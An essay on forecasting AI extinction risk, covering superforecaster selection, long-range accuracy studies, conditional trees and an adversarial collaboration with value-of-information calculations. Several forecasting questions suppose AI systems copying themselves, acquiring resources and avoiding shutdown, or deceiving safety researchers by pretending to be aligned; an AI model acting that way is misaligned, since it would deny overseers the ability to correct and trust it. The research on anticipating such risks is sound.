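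The original method of finding superforecasters was to start with thousands of people, ask them at least 100 questions that would resolve within six to nine months, and keep the best 2%. Organisers who can't wait that long can score people straight away by comparing their forecasts with the crowd's.

But most measures in this second-ranked kind do not test whether someone can predict others. Proxy scoring, for example, measures how far a person's own forecast is from the crowd's. Atanasov and Himmelstein left reciprocal scoring out of their new analysis because the Good Judgment Project, which supplied their data, had not collected the extra answers it requires. Their ranking therefore mainly supports the idea that people close to a good crowd tend to be accurate. That works when the crowd is right on average. The crowd in their data got frequent feedback about what really happened, but nobody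 can say whether the crowd is right on average about extinction.

Their review also gives a reason to be careful about relying on agreement among forecasters. If 19 of 20 equally skilled forecasters give the same answer, the twentieth may have useful information that the others lack, and adding her to a group could improve its forecast more than adding another of the 19. A measure of closeness to the crowd would rank her last. Atanasov and Himmelstein also describe the contribution score, which measures how much the crowd's accuracy falls when one person is left out. This score can show her value, but only after the question resolves.

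Another approach is to test people directly. Mark Himmelstein and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute developed the Forecasting Proficiency Test, which combines real forecasting questions with puzzles about patterns, probabilities and updating on new evidence. The whole test accounts for more than 60% of the variation in how well people forecast in other settings, and the puzzles alone account for around 40%. The test is better at identifying the worst forecasters than the best, so it would help an organiser keep careless people off a panel but would be less useful for deciding between two capable groups that disagree, like those in the tournament.

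All of this research measures skill on questions that resolved within months. The short review *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* finds that even in fields where outcomes are easy to check, it is unclear whether top generalist forecasters outperform experts.

### Accuracy over decades

Few people have checked forecasts made decades ahead. The main exception is a set of questions that Tetlock put to specialists and other well-informed people in 1988 and 1997, and could fully score only in 2022. Participants estimated the chance that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers, or that their borders would change, within 5, 10 and 25 years. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues report the results in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*.

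Only 13 people took part in 1988, four of them experts on nuclear proliferation. Only 34 took part in 1997, including 11 experts on proliferation and nine on borders. Most finished the nuclear questions in about an hour.

Experts forecast nuclear weapons better than non-experts did, with an average Brier score across the three horizons of 0.034, compared with 0.057. They even beat a rule based on how often such changes actually occurred, which could be known only in hindsight. Experts and non-experts did about equally well on borders, scoring 0.097 and 0.092. As the horizon lengthened, errors grew about two and a half times as fast on borders as on nuclear weapons.

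Accuracy fell faster on the subject where expertise had given no advantage in the shorter-range forecasts. Tetlock and colleagues cautiously suggest that, if this pattern holds more widely, an organiser could use performance over five years as a hint about whom to trust over 25. But the comparison covers only two subjects, and the nuclear result rests on three countries, India, Pakistan and North Korea. The nuclear result is also sensitive to luck. Counting Iran as a nuclear power by 2022, which the researchers thought moderately plausible, would have increased the experts' advantage, and assuming that a nuclear war had occurred would have removed it.

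The study can't be used to learn much about extinction, partly because of how it recorded answers. Participants chose a probability from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points, and the researchers told them to round anything below 5% down to zero. About 65% of all answers were zero. The tournament's forecasts of 0.38% and 3% for extinction from AI would both have been recorded as zero on that scale.

The researchers also chose subjects where change was slow but did happen. Over 25 years, about 12% of the nuclear questions and 23% of the border questions ended in a change. This gave skilled people some changes to predict correctly, whereas human extinction has no earlier cases from which to estimate a rate.

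The economist David Rhys Bernard has worked with another source of long-run answers, randomised trials whose researchers followed participants for years. Forecasters can predict a programme's later effects when the researchers already have the results, so their long-range forecasts can be scored at once. Trials also measure what an intervention caused. But people who forecast a school programme's effect on adult earnings can look at earlier programmes, so success there would be only indirect evidence of skill at forecasting unprecedented events.

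### Whose belief should be forecast?

Anyone who uses predicted beliefs as a substitute for the truth has to choose whose beliefs to predict. In the tournament, superforecasters put the probability of extinction by 2100 at 1%, and experts put it at 6%. Four months of argument hardly moved either group, so a forecast of either group's final beliefs would have been close to its initial ones. Over such a period, choosing the group matters much more than predicting its beliefs accurately, though this might change over ten years of new evidence.

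The short-run results give no general reason to prefer superforecasters or experts, but they give some reason to choose by subject. The AI experts of 2022 were better than the superforecasters at predicting what AI systems would be able to do. That advantage doesn't necessarily extend to predicting whether such systems would kill everyone, which also depends on politics, war and how well isolated communities survive.

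Whichever group an organiser chooses, its median is a better target than any single member's forecast, given how much taking the median improved accuracy in the tournament. Mixing the two groups is harder to justify. The average of 1% and 6% is 3.5%, which represents neither group's typical opinion and would shift if more experts dropped out. If forecasters predict the two medians separately, readers can see the disagreement and whether forecasters expect new evidence to bring the groups together. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* takes a similar approach to the risk of biological catastrophe. It treats the tournament's forecasts as the best available, but warns that superforecasters and experts disagree substantially and that the forecasts may be wrong.

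The case for giving extra weight to the participants with the best intersubjective scores is weaker. Doing so would cut the superforecasters' estimate of the risk of extinction from AI by three quarters, based on a skill that may partly consist of holding typical opinions. Karger and colleagues themselves said that such measures should be trusted only after they are shown to help predict events, and it has not yet been possible to test this on long-range questions.

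More questions will be resolved in 2030, including ones about labour-force participation, spending on computer research and whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave the last a 1% chance and experts 9%. The answers will show whether the people who predicted others well in 2022 were also better at forecasting eight years ahead, though 2030 is still far from 2100.

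## Conditional trees: asking which near-term events would change a forecast of extinction

Anyone who forecasts a group's later beliefs has to decide which group to trust. A crux avoids part of that problem because it is an observable event, but someone first has to find events that would change the forecast. Specialists commented on the draft questions for the 2022 tournament, but the organisers hadn't systematically worked out which answers would change a forecast of extinction the most.

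*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes the Forecasting Research Institute's attempt to fill this gap, which ran from May 2022 to October 2023. The researchers asked people, most of them worried about AI, which warning signs would change their minds. They then turned the responses into questions that resolve and measured how much each question's outcome would change a forecast.

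### From interviews to questions

A conditional tree is a diagram that branches on whether certain events happen and ends in a probability for the ultimate question. Here that question was whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, using the tournament's definition of extinction.

The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each person first gave a probability for the ultimate question. They then named events that were at least 10% likely to happen by about 2030 and would raise that probability a lot. They picked the best one, said what their probability would be if it happened, and usually repeated the exercise for two later dates. If someone's probability was already very high, the interviewer sometimes asked for events that would lower it. The researchers offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview led to one of the most valuable questions.

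Thirteen of the 21 experts already put the risk above 10%, and only one put it below 1%, while the median expert in the tournament had said 3%. The researchers included the three superforecasters to get some ideas from people who thought the risk was low.

The institute's staff then rewrote the ideas so that they could be resolved. One expert had imagined AI locking many people out of some important part of life, as if blacklisted, followed by an inadequate response. The final version, called "administrative disempowerment", covers five kinds of harm by 2030. For example, it resolves as "yes" if AI systems cut off at least 1% of a country's people from a significant part of their money for a year, or stop 5% of its adult citizens from voting in a national election. But it leaves out the inadequate response, and it might also count fairly mundane events, such as automated fraud checks that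 freeze a lot of bank accounts.

The interviews led to 75 questions, though staff never finished wording some of them. Eight superforecasters, who all put the risk of extinction from AI at no more than about 1%, spent roughly a minute on each question. They estimated the probability that the event would happen and the probability of extinction if it did. Their probability of extinction if it didn't happen follows from those two numbers and their overall probability of extinction.

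The researchers used these quick answers, along with the judgments of five people who knew the worried experts' views well, to choose questions for a longer survey. They asked the superforecasters to spend about 20 minutes on each question. In this survey and a later supplement, the superforecasters rated 13 questions from the interviews and ten popular ones from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold. Eleven worried experts also took part, but each answered only three or six questions.

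### How much an answer would teach

A crux is valuable if it has a reasonable chance of happening and would noticeably change someone's credence. Even an event that would multiply the risk by a hundred has little value if it almost certainly won't happen.

McCaslin and colleagues combine the two considerations using entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. For a credence *p*, it is

H(*p*) = −*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*)

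This is zero when someone is certain and highest when *p* is 50%. Let *u* be a person's credence in the ultimate question, *q* the chance of the crux, *u*₁ her credence if it happens and *u*₀ her credence if it doesn't. The value of information is her uncertainty now minus the uncertainty she expects to have once she knows the answer:

VOI = H(*u*) − [*q* H(*u*₁) + (1 − *q*) H(*u*₀)]

It is also the improvement she should expect in her logarithmic score on the ultimate question. The maximum is H(*u*), because learning the answer to the ultimate question would remove all her uncertainty about it. The researchers report each crux's value as a percentage of this maximum. Otherwise, people who think extinction is very unlikely would give every crux a tiny value because they have little uncertainty to remove.

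Suppose someone puts the risk of extinction at 25%. She thinks a certain crux, perhaps a breakthrough in safety research, has a 20% chance of happening. Her credence will fall to 6.2% if it happens and rise to 29.7% if it doesn't. These numbers are coherent, since 0.20 × 0.062 + 0.80 × 0.297 = 0.25.

Her uncertainty is now 0.562. It would fall to 0.232 after a breakthrough but rise to 0.608 without one, because her forecast would move from 25% to 29.7%, which is closer to 50%. The weighted average is 0.20 × 0.232 + 0.80 × 0.608, or 0.533. She therefore expects her uncertainty to fall by 0.029, or about 5%.

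A crux with a one-in-five chance of cutting a forecaster's credence by three quarters would remove only about 5% of her uncertainty on average.

### The leading questions

The table shows the five questions that the superforecasters found most informative and the two that the experts found most informative. The third column is the average factor by which the superforecasters would multiply their credence in extinction if the event happened.

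| Event | Chance, superforecasters | Change in risk | Share of maximum, superforecasters | Share of maximum, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over a million people and the response is ineffective (by 2050) | 6% | ×23 | 6.34% | not asked |
| Administrative disempowerment (by 2030) | 16% | ×13 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Deep-learning revenue doubles every two years (to 2030) | 33% | ×2.5 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
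| Developers shut down a power-seeking AI (by 2050) | 38% | ×2.4 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| Experts think extinction-level pathogens are feasible (by 2030) | 39% | ×1.9 | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| High AI spending, alignment hard, little political attention (by 2070) | 38% | ×1.3 | 0.54% | 10.19% |
| No aligned AGI (by 2070) | 34% | ×0.8 | 0.37% | 14.71% |

Even the superforecasters' best question would remove only 6.34% of their uncertainty on average. The experts expected to learn more, but mostly from the later questions. For them, questions about 2050 or later averaged 5.9% on this measure, and questions about 2030 averaged 0.63%. Since even the worried experts didn't expect to learn much by 2030, a few years of watching seems unlikely to settle the argument.

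The first two rows look impossible because they average the answers of different people. Some thought the event fairly likely and would barely react to it, while one thought it very unlikely and would react strongly. No individual said that the event had a 16% chance and would multiply the risk by 13, which would make the risk involving that event about twice the total risk.

That person put the chance of administrative disempowerment at 0.5% and said it would raise their credence in extinction from 0.1% to 10%. Half of the extinction risk they saw therefore came from futures in which this event happens, and the question scored 25% of the maximum for them. Without this person, the question's average would drop from 3.55% to about 0.5%. Even by this person's estimate, the event most likely won't happen by 2030, and they should then lower their credence in extinction from 0.1% to 0.05%. The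 top question in the table also ranked first because of one person's strong opinion.

The superforecasters agreed more about the pathogen question, which is unusual because it resolves without anyone being harmed. It resolves yes only if at least 60% of a panel of biologists say that within 70 years people will probably be able to make a pathogen that threatens human extinction, and at least 30% say it could probably be made for under $5 million.

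The superforecasters also rated all 16 combinations of four leading questions: the million deaths, administrative disempowerment, the power-seeking AI and the pathogens. They would multiply their credence in extinction by 10.7 if all four events happened, and cut it to about 0.3 times its current level if none did, though they couldn't be sure that none would happen until 2050.

### "No aligned AGI"

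The experts' top question resolves as "yes" if no AI system meets four conditions by 2070. The system must score highly on a test covering 57 subjects and on a programming test, and a panel of experts must agree that it does well on the best available alignment tests. The fourth condition is a survey of leading safety researchers in which the median respondent is at least 75% confident that the system is aligned and not just pretending to be, and fewer than a tenth are less than 50% confident.

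A forecast on this crux is therefore partly a forecast of what safety researchers will believe. If a deceptive system fooled them, the question could resolve as if aligned AGI existed. Four of the seven questions in the table need a panel or survey of experts to resolve them, so looking for cruxes reduces the dependence on expert opinion but doesn't remove it.

The two groups also updated in opposite directions on this question. If there is no aligned AGI by 2070, the experts would on average multiply their credence in extinction by 1.5, while the superforecasters would multiply theirs by 0.8. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters may have taken "no aligned AGI" as a sign that there was no AGI at all. If so, the question combines whether AGI exists with whether it is aligned, and the same answer could make one person more worried and another less.

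### Nine times as informative as what?

The main result is that the interview questions were more informative to superforecasters than popular questions from forecasting sites. Among questions resolving by about 2030, they were on average nine times as informative (p = .025). Among later questions the ratio was eleven, but this difference could more easily be due to chance (p = .10). The most informative popular question, whether OpenAI will announce by mid-2027 that it has solved the core problems of aligning superintelligence, scored only 0.28%. Questions on whether a language model will beat a top chess player and whether AI will generate a full film scored almost zero.

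The comparison somewhat favors the interviews. People write questions for forecasting sites for many reasons, including fun, and McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that a deliberate search for informative questions should be expected to do better. The researchers also chose most of the 13 interview questions because they had done well in the first round, but chose the other ten mainly for their popularity.

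The researchers drew two of the 13 questions at random from the bottom half of the first-round rankings. One, about AI systems that buy goods on their own, scored 0.02%, and the other, about declining social institutions, scored 0.26%. Their average was 0.14%, compared with 0.12% for the ten popular questions. This is only two questions, but it suggests that much of the advantage came from sorting the questions after the interviews. Sorting hundreds of existing questions in the same way might turn up some good ones with much less effort.

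The interviews probably added something, because the experts cared about subjects that the sites had neglected. Questions about harm from AI and questions about alignment each made up 20% of the interview set, but only 7% and 12%, respectively, of the questions on the sites. One of the researchers compared the experts' 31 ideas about alignment with the existing questions and judged that only two were fully or mostly covered.

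### How far to trust the ratings

The ranking of individual questions is very uncertain because there were only eight superforecasters, and only four to six experts on each question. Within each group, no two questions had ratings that differed by a statistically significant amount. The raters were all either worried experts or sceptical superforecasters, so the study can't show whether the groups valued different questions because of their expertise or because of their views on the risk.

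The ratings also changed when the same people rated the questions again. For the 2030 questions, the correlation between the superforecasters' one-minute ratings and their 20-minute ratings two months later was 0.03. In the first round, every superforecaster whose answer was recorded gave the question about deep-learning revenue no value, but it ranked second among the 2030 questions in the later round. The person who gave administrative disempowerment 25% had given it 1.8% in the first round, although its wording hadn't changed.

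The low correlation could mean that the quick ratings are bad and the slow ones are good, or that both are noisy. The second possibility would be more serious because the main results depend on the slow ratings. Repeating the slow survey with the same people would help to tell which explanation is right. Ratings of the later questions had a much higher correlation, 0.99, but this seems to come mostly from the question about a million deaths. Correlations for the other later questions were between 0.1 and 0.4.

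Small probabilities make this harder. The superforecasters' average credence in extinction from AI was 0.25%. Someone with that credence who gives an event a 38% chance can't coherently say that it would raise the risk above 0.66%, because 0.38 × 0.66% is already 0.25%. Forecasters often broke this rule at first and were asked to revise their answers. The revisions made the numbers consistent, but the forecasters may still not have had a clear sense of the difference between a 0.3% risk and a 0.6% risk.

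### Do people update as they say they will?

The value of information depends on people's predictions of how they will react to news. Nobody in the study had yet seen the news and changed their mind, and there is reason to think people predict their reactions badly.

*Updating* (Zhao, Crupi and colleagues, 2012) reports three experiments comparing how people judge a claim when they suppose something is true with how they judge it when they learn it is true. An ideal reasoner would judge the claim the same way in both cases, but participants changed their judgments less when they were only supposing. Aina, Amelio and Bruett (2024) also found that people treat hypothetical information as less informative than they should, and have particular trouble when the possible pieces of news aren't equally informative. Most warning signs are of this kind, since people would learn a lot from a disaster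 and very little from another year without one.

If this applies to forecasts of extinction, the scores in the table are too low, possibly by a lot. For example, if the person who would really move from 25% to 6.2% or 29.7% predicted only half of each movement, she would say 15.6% and 27.4%. The crux would then score 1.1% of the maximum instead of 5.2%.

But these experiments didn't involve beliefs that people had defended for years. People who have publicly taken a side on AI risk might react less than they predict, because they can find a reason why the event doesn't count. In the 2022 tournament, months of argument barely changed anyone's views.

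There is a little direct evidence that these superforecasters' beliefs can change for reasons outside the tree. Between July 2023 and the spring of 2024, two of the seven who answered both surveys raised their credence in extinction about fourfold, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. The other five didn't change theirs. McCaslin and colleagues say the two may have been reacting to events in those months or to thinking through the scenarios. Both changes were larger than the average change superforecasters expected if deep-learning revenue kept doubling or if developers had to shut down a power-seeking AI.

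The researchers propose surveying the participants again once the 2030 questions have resolved, and comparing their new credences with the ones they predicted. This test will be useful but hard to interpret, because much else will have happened by then. Suppose someone predicted in 2023 that her credence would be 0.2% if there was no administrative disempowerment. None occurs, but in 2030 she says 1%. She may have misjudged her reaction, or she may have reacted correctly to something else. Her 0.2% was an average over everything else that might happen, so the researchers can only check whether such predictions are right on average. A group of eight, all reacting to the same few years of history, is too small for that.

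A quicker test would use a subject where the final answer also arrives soon. The institute has already tried conditional trees on baseball games, and McCaslin and colleagues suggest comparing those results with the results on AI.

As of December 2026, the test on AI is some years away. The earliest deadline among the interview questions that participants rated at length is 2030. One of these questions could resolve as "yes" before then, but none can resolve as "no" until then. One question from the larger set is due in 2026. It resolves as "yes" if at least two of three things happen, such as AI systems writing three published review articles or three commercial apps without human help. This question wasn't in the longer survey, so it can test at most a one-minute judgment. Anyone can forecast on four of the leading questions in Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a public series that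 opened in August 2024 and is scheduled to end in 2100.

### A conditional forecast is not a causal effect

A forecast in a conditional tree is the probability of extinction that someone would assign on learning that a certain event had happened. An event can be a sign of danger without causing any, so preventing it may not make people safer, even if extinction is much more likely when it happens.

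Karger and colleagues use the example of a mask mandate to explain the difference. Suppose organisers ask how many Americans will die of COVID-19 if the government mandates masks, and how many will die if it doesn't. A government is more likely to impose a mandate when the pandemic is bad, so a forecaster may predict more deaths with a mandate than without one, even if she is sure that masks save lives.

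For example, suppose a severe wave and a mild wave are equally likely. Without a mandate, the severe wave would kill 400,000 people and the mild one 100,000. A mandate would cut deaths by a fifth in either case, and the government imposes one in 80% of severe waves and 20% of mild ones. If there is a mandate, the wave has an 80% chance of being severe, so the expected toll is 0.8 × 320,000 + 0.2 × 80,000, or 272,000. If there is no mandate, that chance is 20%, and the expected toll is 0.2 × 400,000 + 0.8 × 100,000, or 160,000. The forecast is therefore 112,000 deaths higher with a mandate than without one, even though always imposing a mandate would save 50,000 lives on average compared with never imposing one.

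To avoid this, Karger and colleagues had each policy in their COVID-19 tournament take effect immediately. If forecasters in March 2020 had to assume a mandate starting in March 2021, they would also have to guess what the pandemic would look like a year later. An ordinary forecast of deaths already includes some chance that the government will adopt the policy later, so organisers who want the policy's full effect should also ask how many deaths there would be if the government didn't adopt it.

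The superforecasters and experts in the study of AI risk answered ordinary conditional questions, and the researchers deliberately allowed cruxes that were only signs of danger. This is reasonable for people who want to know what to watch for. But preventing a sign of danger doesn't necessarily reduce the danger. For example, a ban on letting AI systems freeze bank accounts would make administrative disempowerment less likely, but it wouldn't necessarily make extinction less likely and might even remove a useful warning.

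The experts thought extinction was about twice as likely if administrative disempowerment happened as if it didn't. Will Aldred, a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, agreed that such an event would suggest that AI is dangerous, but he wasn't sure whether this outweighed its potential to frighten governments and companies into acting. The institute replied that very few experts had answered the question, and that those who did may not have expected this type of incident to provoke a strong response. In its other study of AI risk, a similar group of worried people thought that escalating incidents with many deaths or heavy damage would lower the risk, largely for the reason Aldred gave.

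A conditional forecast mixes the two effects. Organisers could separate them by asking first how dangerous AI would turn out to be if the incident happened, and then how much the reaction to the incident would reduce that danger.

### When the condition fails

Conditional forecasts are also hard to score, because only one of the two conditions can come true. Metaculus handles this with conditional pairs. Its *Introducing Conditional Pairs* (2023) gives the example of whether Google's parent company would fall below $1 trillion in value by 2025. Forecasters thought this was 56% likely if Microsoft's search engine Bing reached 5% of the market by March 2024, and 44% likely if it didn't. If Bing fell short, Metaculus would annul the first forecast, so nobody would gain or lose points on it, and score the second like any other.

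This is fair, and a forecaster still does best to report her true credence on both sides. But it gives her little reason to work hard on the unlikely side, even though the most informative forecasts in a tree are often there. The superforecasters gave the million-deaths crux a 6% chance. If a forecaster's credence on the "yes" side is off by ten percentage points, the error adds 0.01 to her expected Brier score if the event happens, but only 0.0006 on average, because there is a 94% chance that nobody will score the forecast.

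A conditional forecast can also affect which of its branches gets tested. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) studies forecasts that change what happens, such as a prediction of rising COVID-19 cases that leads a government to prevent them. Conditional forecasts help because the forecaster can say what will happen with and without a government response. But her forecasts may influence the government's choice, and people can test only the forecast for the choice it makes. If she greatly exaggerates the danger of some use of AI and governments ban it, nobody will discover the exaggeration.

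In each pair of conditional forecasts, even the one whose condition comes true can't be scored on extinction itself until 2100. Organisers could reward careful answers sooner by scoring forecasts of what a named group will say about extinction once the crux has resolved, though only the forecast for the outcome that occurred could be scored.

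## The adversarial collaboration on AI risk: peers' future beliefs as evidence

A crux can also be a change in what people believe. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI risk and asked them to look for events by 2030 that would change their minds. For each side, the most informative event would be for people who currently shared its view to change their minds.

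Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues call the project an adversarial collaboration in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). In this format, opponents show that they can describe each other's positions fairly, then agree in advance on what evidence would change their views.

### Eight weeks of argument

The 11 sceptics, nine superforecasters and two specialists, had all put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the 2022 tournament. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well, and the organisers expected them to put the risk above 10%. The ultimate question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

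Participants debated on an online forum for eight weeks. Every two weeks, each had a video call with someone from the other side, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

The sceptics' median credence rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Some of this small convergence came from events outside the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them cited how politicians and the public had begun to respond to AI that spring. One of the three went from 60% to 30%. Yet concerned participants had often said that new policies would hardly change their forecasts, so their predictions of their own reactions may be unreliable.

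In a final survey, each group summarised the other's best arguments in much the same way as the other group did. Misunderstanding is therefore unlikely to be the main reason they still disagreed.

### Measuring whether a crux brings people together

Value of information measures how much one person expects to learn from a crux. Rosenberg and colleagues also wanted to know whether the answer would bring two people closer together, so they calculated each crux's value of discrimination. If two people have credences *a* and *b* in the ultimate question, their disagreement is

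D(*a*, *b*) = (*a* − *b*) × log₁₀ { [*a*/(1 − *a*)] / [*b*/(1 − *b*)] }

This measure is zero when they agree. It is larger for forecasts of 0.1% and 1% than for forecasts of 20% and 20.9%, because the ratio of the odds is much larger. *Scoring Alternative Forecast Distributions* (2018) explains where such a measure comes from. Each person expects her own forecast to earn a better logarithmic score than the other person's, and the total disagreement is the sum of these two expected advantages.

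Let *q* be the chance of the crux, *a*₁ and *b*₁ the two credences if it happens, and *a*₀ and *b*₀ the credences if it doesn't. The value of discrimination is the disagreement now minus the disagreement expected afterwards:

VOD = D(*a*, *b*) − [*q* D(*a*₁, *b*₁) + (1 − *q*) D(*a*₀, *b*₀)]

A positive value means the two people should end up closer together on average, and a negative value means further apart. They usually disagree about *q* too, so the researchers combine their estimates using the geometric mean of their odds. For example, if one person gives the crux a 99% chance and the other 1%, *q* is 50%.

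### The best shared crux

The most promising shared crux concerned ARC Evals (now METR), which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. Participants forecast whether it or a similar project would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could do three things: plan effectively how to copy themselves without human help, acquire resources, and avoid being shut down "in the wild". The median concerned participant gave this a 25% chance and the median sceptic 1%.

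Pairing each sceptic with each concerned participant gives 121 pairs. For 49 of them, one of two versions of this question was the best crux for reducing disagreement. The next best crux, whether an AI would write and release better AI-writing software without being asked, was best for only seven pairs.

Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the calculation with the middle-ranked pair, a sceptic they call Blake and a concerned participant they call Yael.

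| | Blake | Yael | Gap in points | Disagreement, D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 | 0.493 |
| If the evaluator finds the abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 | 0.696 |
| If it doesn't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 | 0.401 |

Blake gives the finding a 15% chance and Yael gives it 31.5%, which combine to about 22%. Their expected disagreement is 0.22 × 0.696 + 0.78 × 0.401, or about 0.466, which is 5.35% lower than now. The researchers reduce the current gap of 22.7 points by that percentage and get 21.5. Averaging the two possible gaps directly gives 21.7, so either way the pair should end up only about one point closer.

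Resolving the crux is expected to bring Yael and Blake closer because the evaluator will probably not find the abilities, which would make Yael less worried. If it does find them, Yael's credence rises by almost eight points, Blake's hardly moves, and the gap widens.

The average gap afterwards also depends on whose odds one uses. It is still 22.7 points with Yael's 31.5%, but 20.9 with Blake's 15%. By the law of iterated expectations, coherent people should expect no change on average in their own credence, so a crux can be expected to reduce the gap in percentage points only if the two people disagree about its probability.

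Participants also disagreed about what the finding would mean. One sceptic would raise their estimate from 0.02% to 5%, because an AI that could spread like a virus would make later disasters much more plausible. One concerned participant would lower theirs from 60% to 3%, reasoning that nobody sensible would test a powerful system so openly, and that a system which let testers see such abilities would probably be aligned.

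As of December 2026, this question cannot have resolved as "no", because its deadline is four years away. A "yes" requires a conclusion on all three abilities, reached under real or very realistic conditions. In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute found that people are losing ways of catching misbehaving agents. That finding is relevant to shutdown, but it doesn't show that a model can copy itself or acquire resources.

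The shutdown condition is also ambiguous. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked whether an AI could meet it by paying several cloud companies to run spare copies, or would have to break into secure computing clusters, which is much harder. If evaluators disagree, a panel of experts has to work out what most of them believe, so even this crux may depend partly on expert opinion.

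### When peers change their minds

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of the 33 most promising and about an hour on each of four more detailed questions. The table shows some of the most informative questions that resolve by 2030. The last two columns give each group's median value of information as a share of the maximum.

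| Event by 2030 | Chance, sceptics | Chance, concerned | Value, sceptics | Value, concerned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters become much more worried | 5% | 30% | 1.15% | 0.43% |
| Alignment researchers become much less worried | 3% | 20% | 0% | 2.43% |
| Evaluator finds dangerous autonomous abilities | 1% | 25% | 0.90% | 1.35% |
| Major powers at war for a year | 2% | 11.5% | 0.00% | 2.04% |
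| Theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 5% | 0.01% | 1.51% |
| Superforecasters expect technology that could cause extinction | 20% | 40% | 0.45% | 0% |

Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had given a median probability of 0.38% for extinction from AI. The sceptics' top question was whether the median superforecaster from that group, surveyed again in 2030, would give an AI catastrophe of this kind "a 5% or greater probability". The median sceptic's own credence would be 1% if so and 0.02% if not.

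The concerned group's top question was whether, by 2030, at least three of five alignment researchers (Paul Christiano, Nate Soares, Neel Nanda, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah) would say that their own credence in the ultimate question "has halved". The median concerned participant's credence would be 6% if they did and 32% if they didn't.

Both results held up fairly well when the researchers redrew the sample at random to see how much luck mattered. The superforecaster question beat each of the other questions in about three quarters of the redrawn sceptic groups. The alignment-researcher question stayed near the top for the concerned group in almost every redraw.

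Each side cared much less about the other side's authorities. Of the nine sceptics who answered the question about alignment researchers, seven wouldn't change their credence at all. One of them, Gus, wrote that alignment researchers "seem to think very differently to me" and that it would depend on why they had changed their minds.

The question of whether the researchers will become less worried is expected to push the two sides apart. Riley, a concerned participant who puts the risk at 30%, would lower that to 15% if they did and raise it to 33.8% if they didn't. Claire, a sceptic who puts it at one in a billion, wouldn't change her estimate either way. Since both think the researchers probably won't change their minds, their expected disagreement rises by 10.33% on this measure, the largest increase for any of the questions.

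But it is hard to compare how much the two groups trust each other, because the questions were not symmetric. The superforecasters' median would have to rise about thirteenfold, while the alignment researchers' credences would only have to halve. A sceptic at 0.1% also has little room to become less worried, whatever alignment researchers say. Organisers could test sceptics' trust in alignment researchers more fairly by asking about an event that would make those researchers more worried.

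### New evidence or following the group

The Forecasting Research Institute suggests two reasons why people might find their peers' future beliefs so informative. They may assume that if people whose reasoning they trust have changed their minds, surprising new evidence must have appeared. Or they may defer to their intellectual or social group. The institute thinks the first explanation is more likely, but leaves testing between the two to future work.

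The evidence explanation fits the answers well. A sceptic in 2023 couldn't list everything that might go wrong with AI by 2030, but could expect other superforecasters to notice most of it. A question about their median therefore covers many possible warning signs at once, including ones nobody has thought of. If this explanation is right, the median is a useful summary of the evidence.

The size of the expected changes fits this explanation too. If the concerned participants had only meant to copy the alignment researchers, they might have halved their own credence, as Riley would. But the median participant expected to end up at 6%, about a quarter of the starting figure, perhaps because they imagined a breakthrough big enough to convince several researchers at once. This is weak evidence, since participants could also have imagined the researchers' credences falling by much more than half.

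Some participants also seem to have changed their forecasts in response to other people's views. One sceptic doubled their forecast "in light of most people being above me", citing the wisdom of crowds. Another raised theirs partly because they heard that someone they had talked to was more worried than expected. Such changes can be reasonable, because other people's opinions are evidence, but they become a problem when someone later counts the changed forecast as an independent opinion.

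The sceptics' top question is especially open to this. The nine superforecasters among them took part in the 2022 tournament, so they belong to the group whose median will settle the question. If superforecasters raise their credences because they see other superforecasters doing so, they help push the median towards the 5% that they would treat as evidence.

### How one result becomes three

Suppose four forecasters, Maya, Owen, Priya and Tom, each put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 1%. Then a laboratory publishes a test result that is six times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Each forecaster should multiply their odds by six, from 1 to 99 to 6 to 99, which raises their estimate to 5.7%.

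Maya reads the result and moves to 5.7%. Owen hasn't read it, but he trusts Maya, infers that she has found something important, and also moves to 5.7%. Neither has made a mistake. Priya sees that both have become more worried and assumes that each has found a separate result of the same strength, so she multiplies her odds by six twice and arrives at 27%. Tom sees three worried colleagues, multiplies his odds by six three times, and arrives at 69%.

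All four changes come from one test result. The group's median is now 16%, almost three times what the evidence supports, and in a survey the four experts would appear to have become more worried independently. A reader who treated their answers as four separate pieces of evidence would repeat Tom's mistake on a larger scale.

A forecast can also change without any new evidence. In the 2023 project, one sceptic's forecast rose only because they corrected a typing error. A colleague who saw the new number without the explanation might have mistaken it for a change of mind.

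### Telling the two apart

Organisers could test the explanations by randomly dividing forecasters who start with similar credences into three groups. The first would read a new test result. The second would learn only that respected peers had raised their credence from 1% to 5.7% because of new evidence. The third would get both and be told that the peers had read the same result.

If people treat their peers' beliefs only as a sign of evidence, all three groups should end up near 5.7%, because anyone who has read the result has nothing more to learn from the peers' reaction. If people also follow their group, those who see both the result and the reaction should move further than those who read only the result. If they moved to 27%, they would have counted the result twice.

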